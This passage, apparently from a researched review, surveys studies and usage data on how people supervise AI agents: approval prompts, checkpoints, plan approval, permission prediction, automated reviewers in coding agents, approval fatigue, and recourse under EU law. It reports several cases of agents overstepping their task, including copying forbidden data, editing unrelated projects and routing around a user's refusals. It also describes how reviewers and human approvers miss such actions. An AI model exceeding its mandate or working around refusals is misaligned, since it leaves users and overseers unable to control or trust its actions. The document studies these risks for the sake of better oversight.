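The assistant asked participants who had chosen "ask me first" about 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said it should never take, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, since $12 for insurance sounds more reasonable than "an optional add-on". They may also have found it easier to say yes to a request than to a general question. The approvals don't show which explanation is right, though the answer matters a great deal for protecting users.

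Most categories contained both useful and unwanted actions, which gave participants some reason to avoid firm rules but explains only part of their caution. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "never" or "do it automatically" to both of the earlier questions about a category, but they turned that answer into a rule in only 11 of those cases. Reading private data was always overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask me first" for it. If all 35 had chosen "never", the system would have stopped 54% of overreach instead of 40% without blocking any required action, though participants couldn't have known this in advance.

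One of the 18 actions was a reply to a dinner host, which makes this the closest of these experiments to Maya's invitation. But the assigned task already included the RSVP, so participants only approved sending it and didn't decide whether to go. The reviewing model let the RSVP through without an approval prompt. That makes sense if the user has already decided to accept, but not if the agent has chosen the answer.

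The rule for sending and publishing was also too broad for social decisions. It covered the RSVP, a message to a roommate and a public post, and 31 of 35 people chose "ask me first" for it. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount or purpose. A user could then let the agent confirm dinner times with Maya but have it ask before telling her anything about money.

Real software would also have to recognise which rule applies. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort software tools into categories from their descriptions. Using those categories, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. The model classified whole tools rather than single messages, so a tool for sending texts would get the same label whether the text accepted a dinner invitation or ended a friendship.

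### What an approval request should show

Even people who decided on every action let 40% of the overreach through. One remedy is to give them more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with office tasks in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and a person can see the problem only if they know the original instruction and where the file's contents came from.

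Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. They saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
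| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Summarising the consequence probably helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline. People who saw the summary decided about five seconds faster than those who had to read the log.

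These figures probably overstate how well all four designs work, because people who expect half of the requests to be bad will look closely. Suppose that only one message in 50 is bad and people stay just as alert, which is an optimistic assumption. For every 50 messages, the most detailed request would take about 14 minutes longer than the short description and catch 0.3 more bad messages, or roughly 45 minutes of extra reading for each additional catch. Users would also refuse about nine more good messages for each additional bad one they caught, if the small drop in approvals of good messages is real. Detailed requests therefore seem worthwhile for a few consequential messages, but not for routine ones such as "see you at eight".

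For Maya's invitation, a useful approval request would show the user's instruction ("accept") above the draft and state what the draft does. If the draft read "Friday sounds lovely, I'll confirm nearer the time", the statement would be "This does not accept the invitation." A statement like this might have kept some of Yang's participants from sending a letter that suspended an investment they had decided to cancel. Hossain and colleagues could base their statements on a record of which files the agent had copied and sent. That kind of record can't show whether a friendly sentence amounts to a yes, so a language model would have to judge that, possibly the same one that wrote the sentence.

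### When to check a longer task

Arranging a dinner for six takes many steps, and a user who approves each one might as well do it alone. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the best places to put checkpoints. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. When something went wrong, people generally went through the same cycle:

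1. They *confirmed*, comparing the result with what they wanted.
2. They *diagnosed*, going back through the steps to find the first mistake.
3. They *corrected* the agent by explaining what to change.
4. They waited while the agent *redid* everything from that step on.

Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a model that minimises the expected time. Suppose the user has checked everything up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

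$$T(i,j) = c_j + P_{\text{ok}}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\,\bigl[D_m + F_m + R_m + V(m-1)\bigr].$$

Here $c_j$ is the time the check takes, and $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the chance that it finds no error. $P_m$ is the chance that the first error was at step $m$. In that case, the user spends $D_m$ finding it and $F_m$ explaining the correction, and the agent takes $R_m$ to redo the work. $V(k)$ is the shortest expected time from step $k$ to the end. The software starts from the last step, which always gets a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every position.

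In a five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right, then 90%, 85% and 85% for the other three. All the times are equal. Once the user has checked step 1, the model places the next checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. It skips the check after step 4 because the later steps are fairly reliable and an error there leaves little to redo.

A simpler calculation shows why checking only once, at the end, can be slow. Suppose an agent organises the dinner in ten steps. A check takes the user 30 seconds, tracing an error takes 5 seconds per step, redoing a step takes a minute, and redone steps are always correct.

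| Mistake | One check, at the end | Checks after steps 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date at step 2 | 30 + 10 + 540 = 580 s | 30 + 10 + 240 + 30 = 310 s |
| Wrong table size at step 9 | 30 + 45 + 120 = 195 s | 30 + 30 + 20 + 120 = 200 s |

With the early mistake, the agent redoes nine steps if the user checks only at the end, but four if the user checks halfway. With the late mistake, the user finds nothing at the halfway check, which takes slightly more time than it saves.

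If each step has a 10% chance of going wrong, checks and repairs take an expected 293 seconds with one check at the end, 229 with two checks, 244 with a check after every second step and 365 with a check after every step. If the chance is only 1% per step, they take an expected 65 seconds with one check and 79 with two. As agents become more reliable, extra checkpoints save less time and can take more time than they save.

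Zhou and colleagues tested the full model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. The checkpoints were preferred by 81% of participants, and one check at the end by 15%.

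Participants had good reason to like the checkpoints, because six of their seven tasks contained an error. People whose agent rarely fails might find the same interruptions annoying. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that users may dislike frequent checks on tasks that look simple, such as filling a shopping cart, even when the agent often gets them wrong.

The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong and that the only loss is time. The first assumption holds for the date and table size of a booking but not for the tone of a message. The second fails when other people are involved. If the agent sends five guests the wrong date, it can send five corrections in a minute, but one guest may already have booked a babysitter. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge such social harm and recommend compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

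The most important checkpoint for the dinner therefore comes before the first message to the guests, even if a check a few steps later would save more time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible has notified the user but given them no control.

### Approving a plan before the agent starts

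A user could also read the whole plan before the agent messages anyone. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, some could do both and some neither. The agent drafted flawed plans for three tasks and correct ones for the other three. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that made many more mistakes than current ones, so the error rates matter less than how people responded to the errors.

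The group that could change nothing gives the clearest picture of how well people judge a plan by reading it:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
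| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

The share of people who trusted the plan barely changed from task to task, although the agent's success rate ranged from near zero to near 100%. He et al. suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", but later thought a couple had needed another look.

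The currency task shows how a plausible plan can mislead. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left out one transaction. A tutorial had explained this limit, but it was easy to forget when the plan included everything the user had asked for.

He and colleagues count all trust in a flawed plan as misplaced, which seems too strict for the credit card task. The agent usually completed that task correctly despite the flaw, so the people who trusted the plan were mostly right about the outcome.

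Letting people edit the plan raised success on the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, because some people split the overloaded step. But people also changed plans that were already correct, and success on the alarm task fell from around 92% to 78%, averaged over the groups. Approving individual actions clearly helped only with the Japan trip, where the plan was correct but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people step in there raised success from about 5% to 23%. Taking part in either stage also made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

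*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), by contrast, cites three agent systems that performed better with a person involved than they did alone. The benefit seems to depend largely on whether people check the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, participants inspected code and ran tests, but these checks often had little to do with the defect the researchers had planted. One participant ran the available checks and, when they passed, "assumed the solution was correct".

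For a dinner with Maya and four other guests, the plan might be "agree a date, book a table, pay the deposit". Most users would approve this plan, and it would be correct, but it doesn't show how hard the agent will press a guest who hesitates. A plan that included the opening message and the rule for choosing between dates would give the user something to judge. It would also take longer to read, and some of He's participants already found the plans too detailed. For a single invitation, a plan hardly helps, since "reply to Maya" leaves the whole decision open.

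### Predicting what the user would allow

An agent could avoid most approval requests if it could predict the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such answers. About 200 Americans imagined training a personal assistant and said which data it could share with services such as a calendar, a bank or the dating app Tinder. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

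The prediction system combined a language model with a second program. The language model used a person's earlier answers and some facts about them, such as their age and attitude to privacy. The second program found people who had given similar answers and suggested what this person would say. Together they predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. When the system acted only on high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but this covered just 26% of requests.

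About 69% of the answers used in the test allowed sharing, so a program that always allowed it would have scored about 69%. The system made about half as many errors as that program would have. When it had none of a person's earlier answers, it scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always allowing sharing.

Wu and colleagues also tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of participants' answers on average. In the rest, participants had asked the assistant to check with them next time. The system's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it can tell when someone would want to be asked.

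The system's errors were also more worrying in the social domain, which included text messages, Instagram and Tinder. It would have allowed 23% of the sharing that people wanted to forbid there, compared with 15% across all areas. Its predictions about the text-messaging tool were among the least accurate, at 76%.

An agent that correctly predicts what the user would approve still doesn't have the user's approval. If a neighbour borrows the user's car because she is sure the user would have agreed, she may be right, but the user still hasn't lent it to her. A user who knowingly tells the agent to act on its predictions does give real consent, but to a standing rule whose contents the user has never seen. That consent may be enough for sharing music preferences, where people largely agree and mistakes do little harm, but it is much weaker for telling Maya why the user can't come on Friday.

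Past answers may also be a poor guide to what people want. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure, so an agent that learned from their approvals might mistake habit or fatigue for preference. When Wu's participants wrongly believed that a service needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. When a participant in Yan's experiment first said "never" and then clicked "allow", it isn't clear which answer a good prediction should match.

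Yan proposes that the agent use past decisions to suggest a rule instead of acting on them directly. For dinner invitations, the agent might ask, "You've accepted Maya's last five invitations. Should I accept the next one if you're free?" The user would see the rule before agreeing to it, and could add "unless I've been out twice that week". Yan hasn't tested this, and many users might decline, since 31 of the 35 participants who set rules chose "ask me first" for at least three of the four categories.

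## Usage records from agents in everyday use

Yan's participants supervised an imaginary day for about two minutes, but companies that run agents can see what people approve over months of real work. The fullest records they have published come from coding agents. Programmers are skilled users who can test what the agent produces and can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic, the main source of these records, also sells the agent and benefits if customers feel comfortable letting it work alone.

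In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Nearly half were in software engineering. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Much of what a social agent does would count as irreversible by that standard.

### From approving to watching

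Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, unless the user switched the requests off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

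Users who stop approving each step can also interrupt the agent more often, because they are supervising it in a different way. Someone who approves each step can stop a mistake by refusing a request, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in. Experienced users seem to move from approving steps to interrupting the agent, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising.

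The change in settings is probably only part of the explanation. If it were the only cause, and sessions were equally long, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it. That is possible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks or spot problems sooner. They are also an unusual group. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably left by then.

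Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than complaint. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 31% because they found the agent slow, already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial, independent check on Anthropic's figures. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. These rates are close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had reported that it asks more often than people interrupt. The two teams may have counted questions differently.

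Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Most of the supervision therefore happened after the agent had finished, which would be too late if the agent were sending a reply to Maya.

Watching the agent also works poorly for social tasks because a message is sent in an instant, before the user can step in. An agent that negotiates the date of a gathering with five guests would give the user more time to interrupt, but only if the user is watching. Even programmers increasingly divide their attention. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

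### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans would have a second model review actions instead of asking users to approve each one. Anthropic justified the change partly by noting that users had approved 97% of permission requests, which it took as a sign that many were clicking without looking (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). But users may have approved so many because nearly all the requests were fine.

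The approval rate can't settle this. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $r$ the share of dangerous requests that users refuse, and $g$ the share of harmless requests that they refuse, for example because the agent chose a clumsy method. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - b\,r - (1-b)\,g.$$

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones, a user who catches every dangerous request approves 96.9% of all requests, and a user who catches none approves 97.0%. Careful reviewers can also have very high approval rates. OpenAI says its automated reviewer for Codex, whose approvals can't be due to boredom, approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, though these aren't the same actions that Claude Code's users saw.

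To tell the two readings apart, someone has to slip in requests that users ought to refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. (Approving it did no harm.) The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous requests, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic reports enough figures to reconstruct the full comparison:

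| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 requests that the reviewer missed, so they would have added little even as a second check.

Testers also became less vigilant during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous requests early on and about 5% after 50 or more other requests. This is the best sign of approval fatigue in the published records, because people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within an afternoon. It isn't conclusive, since each tester saw only one dangerous request and those who got through 50 others first may have been people who click faster. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, because testers approved more than 80% of the dangerous requests even early in the session.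 They may have been in the habit of clicking through requests at work, not understood the request, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. People protecting their own files would probably do better, but nobody has published a similar test on them.

Other figures are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they don't approve everything. But users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, and in an experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as readily as sound ones. The 97% approval rate for individual requests also leaves out whatever users had stopped the agent from asking about. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests switched off.

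*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests that this second group matters a good deal. It examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. The reports can't show how risky either habit is, because nobody knows how many sessions went without incident.

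In a longer record, people became more approving over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

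Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing, justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But justified trust could also explain the fewer comments, since comments on code mostly ask for changes and a reviewer with good reason to approve has fewer to request. Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, which they would need to distinguish the two explanations.

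These figures support both readings of the 97%. Most requests were probably harmless, and most people were probably not checking closely enough to catch the few harmful ones. A long run of approved messages from a social agent would likewise be poor evidence that the user had read them.

### Scope, reversibility and fatigue

Programmers' own accounts help explain why they read some requests and not others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

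| Request or circumstance | Practitioners' response |
|---|---|
| The agent only wants to read | 98.1% more willing to allow it |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% more willing |
| The limits of its access are clear | 81.3% more willing |
| It wants to delete files | 69.2% less willing |
| The action doesn't fit the task | 67.3% less willing |
| It wants access to sensitive data | 61.7% would never allow it |
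| It wants access to email or other personal information | 58.9% would never allow it |

The last row is a problem for social agents, which can do very little without email or messages. The respondents were answering about coding agents, which seldom need either, so they might give more access to an assistant they had installed to handle messages. But they also use agents at work and know roughly how the agents work.

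For the practitioners, scope included what an agent had been asked to do as well as which folders it could open. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed. Similarly, a social agent asked to accept Maya's dinner invitation could use its permission to message her to add that the user would love to host next time.

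How careful users were depended partly on whether an action could be undone. One interviewee relied on backups to reverse mistakes and preferred to do any justified deletion personally. The study recommends that a permission request state whether the action can be undone and how. Most messages cannot be undone, so users would probably stop noticing a warning that appeared on all of them. A social agent would therefore need to reserve it for the replies that matter most.

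Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

Refusals can be as hard to interpret as approvals. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. If a user stops an agent from telling someone about a family problem, the user presumably doesn't want it to tell that person's husband instead, but refusing one message doesn't establish that.

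People who carefully check what an agent produces often still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Someone who edits every sentence of a drafted message might similarly overlook that the agent is about to send it to the whole family.

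Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Telling users to be careful is therefore unlikely to fix a system that asks for their approval too often.

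### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's remedy is to have a model review the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. The model checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Users could already switch it on in March 2026, and it became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. If it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a middle way between frequent approval and none. The reviewer cut the number of stops for human approval by a factor of about 200.

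The test with planted requests is strong evidence that the reviewer does better than a person who approves requests without reading them, but weaker evidence that it does better than a person who pays attention. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an earlier version had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The company called the reviewer "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

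Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This error is easy to make with social instructions. For example, "Sort out Friday with Maya" clearly permits the agent to message her, but it's much less clear whether it permits the agent to decline.

Records from real sessions also suggest that automated review prevents more harm than manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is limited because users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. A model also graded the sessions. On everyday errands in Yan's standing-rules experiment,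 a reviewing model stopped no more overreach than people approving each action individually.

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often offer automated review as the only alternative to constant requests for approval, and that users may have little or no control over how it decides. Claude Code lets users add their own prohibitions and turn the reviewer off. But the default affects everyone who never opens the settings, and developers differ widely in how much freedom they want an agent to have. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between people accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave an agent, and the type of work accounted for 2.1%.

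In October, Anthropic said it would make automated review the default in most Claude apps on the same plans, although the safety figures it had published were only for Claude Code. The review criteria are poorly suited to social messages. Every message to Maya is irreversible and goes outside the user's own systems, so a reviewer that applied the criteria strictly would block them all. A reviewer that accepted any message fitting the user's request might catch a leaked password, but it would have no reason to stop a polite acceptance that the user didn't want. The polls in which most people want to give approval also suggest that many would object to losing that step for messages, even if they had been approving them unread.

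### Email, shopping, scheduling and dating

A brief search found no public data on how often users approve, interrupt or override agents that handle email, shopping, scheduling or dating. Companies may well hold such data. More generally, *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how common action-taking agents are.

Published usage records describe the tasks people give agents, but not how people supervise them. Johnston and colleagues cite a study of a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, whose early users gave it shopping and travel tasks as well as work. Anthropic's February analysis includes a few tasks that resemble a social agent's. Agents that made restaurant reservations scored 3 to 4 out of 10 for autonomy, which means they mostly carried out explicit instructions. Agents that automatically sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy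 and 1.7 for risk.

Claude estimated both scores, and the low risk is reasonable for a reminder about a meeting that everyone has already agreed to. It is little evidence of the risk when an agent decides whether to attend. To show how people supervise that kind of decision, a company would have to publish how often users rewrite a draft, cancel a reply during a veto window or apologise for one afterwards. Apologies would be the hardest to count, because users might make them in person.

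## Recourse after the agent has acted: law, reported cases and studies of appeal

If the agent accepts Maya's invitation on Tuesday without asking and the user finds out on Thursday night, it's too late to approve or veto the decision. The only option left is recourse, which can mean undoing the act, correcting the agent for next time, appealing to a person or getting compensation.

### Four remedies for an unwanted dinner

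| Remedy | What it would mean here | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the act | Withdrawing the message or cancelling | Maya has made plans |
| Correcting the agent | Adding or changing a standing rule | This Friday |
| Appealing to a person | Asking someone with the power to change the decision | Maya may say no, or say yes and mind |
| Compensation | Paying for the food or a lost deposit | What Maya thinks of the user |

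By Thursday Maya has surely read the acceptance. The user can still cancel, but needs to give a reason. The true reason, "my assistant accepted without asking me", may be the kindest, because it shows that the user didn't agree to come and then lose interest. Maya would also learn that software has been answering her messages.

If the user cancels without explanation, the agent might infer that the user is avoiding Maya rather than tired after a long week. To correct the agent, the user would have to give the reason, perhaps as a rule to ask before filling a free evening after three busy days.

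An appeal must go to someone who can change the outcome. A loan applicant can appeal to the bank, where an employee can reconsider the application and approve it. The company that makes the agent can't release the user from a promise to have dinner with Maya. Only Maya can, and she would lose by doing so.

Offering Maya £30 would cover the groceries but might make things worse. A refund from the agent's maker would probably go to the user, who is its customer, rather than to Maya.

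An unwanted refusal is harder to discover than an unwanted acceptance because it adds nothing to the user's calendar. If an agent declines a dinner invitation, the user may not find out until the host mentions it weeks later. By then the dinner is over, and the user can do little except apologise and correct the agent.

Recourse can therefore repair much less than a list of remedies suggests. Let $n$ be the share of mistakes that users notice, $c$ the share of those that they act on, and $f$ the share of the harm that acting then repairs. If all mistakes do equal harm, the share repaired overall is

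$$R = n\,c\,f.$$

In Zhang and colleagues' messaging experiment, 63% of the people whose agent had leaked a secret noticed. The other numbers in this paragraph are made up for illustration. If users noticed 63% of all mistakes, acted on half of those and repaired half of the resulting harm, recourse would remove about 16% of the total harm. If the agent reported each decision at once, users could notice more mistakes and have more time to fix them. If they noticed 95% of mistakes, still acted on half of those and repaired 90% of the resulting harm, recourse would remove about 43% of the total. It would remove none of the harm from steering that nobody notices.

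### Experiments on the right to contest a decision

Even a remedy that people rarely use might make them more willing to accept automated decisions. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, in which 267 people judged a loan approval scenario. The researchers varied how much was at stake, whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm and whether the applicant could contest the decision.

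*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) found that explanations made people feel better informed and that a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Both impressions made the decision seem fairer overall. The paper found no evidence that human oversight had any effect, and suggests that the mere presence of a human overseer may not be enough.

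That seems right, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. If about half of the participants read about an overseer, it could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. Participants' comments also showed drawbacks to the safeguards. People wanted explanations but could feel overloaded by them, and they saw that involving a human could delay the decision.

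Other evidence suggests that people do care about human review when they appeal. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) had people choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. The two results are compatible, because supervising a system in general is different from listening to an applicant and looking at the case again.

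Offering an appeal doesn't always help. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several kinds of appeal against decisions to remove social media content. None made the decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control, than having no appeal at all. In their appeals, people objected to particular decisions and also to automated moderation itself, which an appeal about one post can't settle.

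One possible reason for the difference from the loan experiment is that people can easily approve of a right they only read about, while writing an appeal takes effort and may remind them how little power they have. If so, a "contest this decision" button could make a social agent more attractive to new users but disappoint those who press it.

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studied a situation closer to social life. Groups in a laboratory used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. The researchers explained the algorithm's standard of fairness, showed how it had turned people's preferences into a division, and then let the group change the result together, which they call *outcome control*.

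Explaining the standard didn't make the division seem fairer. Showing people how the algorithm had reached the division had mixed effects, and made some of them think it less fair. Letting people change the division together consistently improved perceived fairness. They could adapt it to things the algorithm didn't know, and they also discovered that no division would suit everyone perfectly.

This is encouraging for group plans, although everyone affected by the division took part in changing it. If an agent proposes a date for a dinner of six, the guests might accept it more readily after trying to find a better one together. But if one user moves the dinner to suit themselves without consulting the others, only that user has outcome control.

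### What may not carry over to a social agent

Except for the one with Lee's groups, these experiments concerned institutions deciding *about* people. A social agent's user can change its settings, so they might care less about a formal appeal than a loan applicant would. Cancelling a dinner also lets down someone who relied on it, which reversing a loan refusal usually doesn't.

Users may well also want to explain their circumstances to an agent. Participants in the loan experiment wanted decision-makers to take personal circumstances into account, though they also wanted consistent treatment. When a user reverses a decision, the agent could ask "What did I not know?" This would give the user a say and the agent better information for next time.

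Explanations could help users contest an agent's decision if they make clear what to object to. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that explanations should support the right to contest, and should therefore cover why an organisation developed and deployed a system as well as how the system reached an outcome. An explanation such as "I accepted because Friday was free" helps a user correct one assumption, but a user who learned that the maker had tuned the agent to favour acceptances could object to the whole policy.

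The experiments may be more informative about Maya than about the user. If the agent turns her down, her position resembles the loan applicant's. She might take a refusal better if the message gave her a way to reach the user personally. None of these experiments tested that, and some users would object because they delegated the refusal to avoid that conversation.

### Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation

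EU law gives people a limited right to contest automated decisions, under Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The article applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

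This wording is still in force, but EU institutions are discussing changes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed a compromise that kept the prohibition (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026).

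That compromise would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This might suit companies that sell autonomous agents, since a person could nearly always have written the agent's reply. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations between the institutions still had to wait for the European Parliament to agree its own position.

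The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

Article 22 was clearly written with banks and employers in mind, and it fits a user's own agent poorly. Agreeing to a dinner has no legal effect, and an unwanted dinner rarely affects anyone as much as a refused loan. An agent's decision to decline a job interview might qualify, but the company that provides the agent could rely on the user's explicit consent. The user could then ask the company for human intervention, but its employee would have no power to reinstate the interview.

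Approval complicates the legal position further. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. If the user taps "send", the company can argue that a human made the decision and that Article 22 doesn't apply. EU regulators have tried to close a similar loophole for institutions with their 2018 guidelines, which reject token involvement and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. A user who approves drafts without reading them has the authority but isn't really reviewing anything, and it isn't obvious that the company should be responsible for that.

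The regulation doesn't help Maya much either, because it exempts purely personal or household activities, which should cover most of what a private user's agent writes to friends. The exemption doesn't extend to the company that supplies the software. Nor does it cover everything a user does. In the Lindqvist case (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing personal data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can see it, isn't a household activity. If an agent posts Maya's photo publicly, its user could therefore take on legal duties that didn't apply when the agent only texted her.

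### When an electronic agent can bind its user

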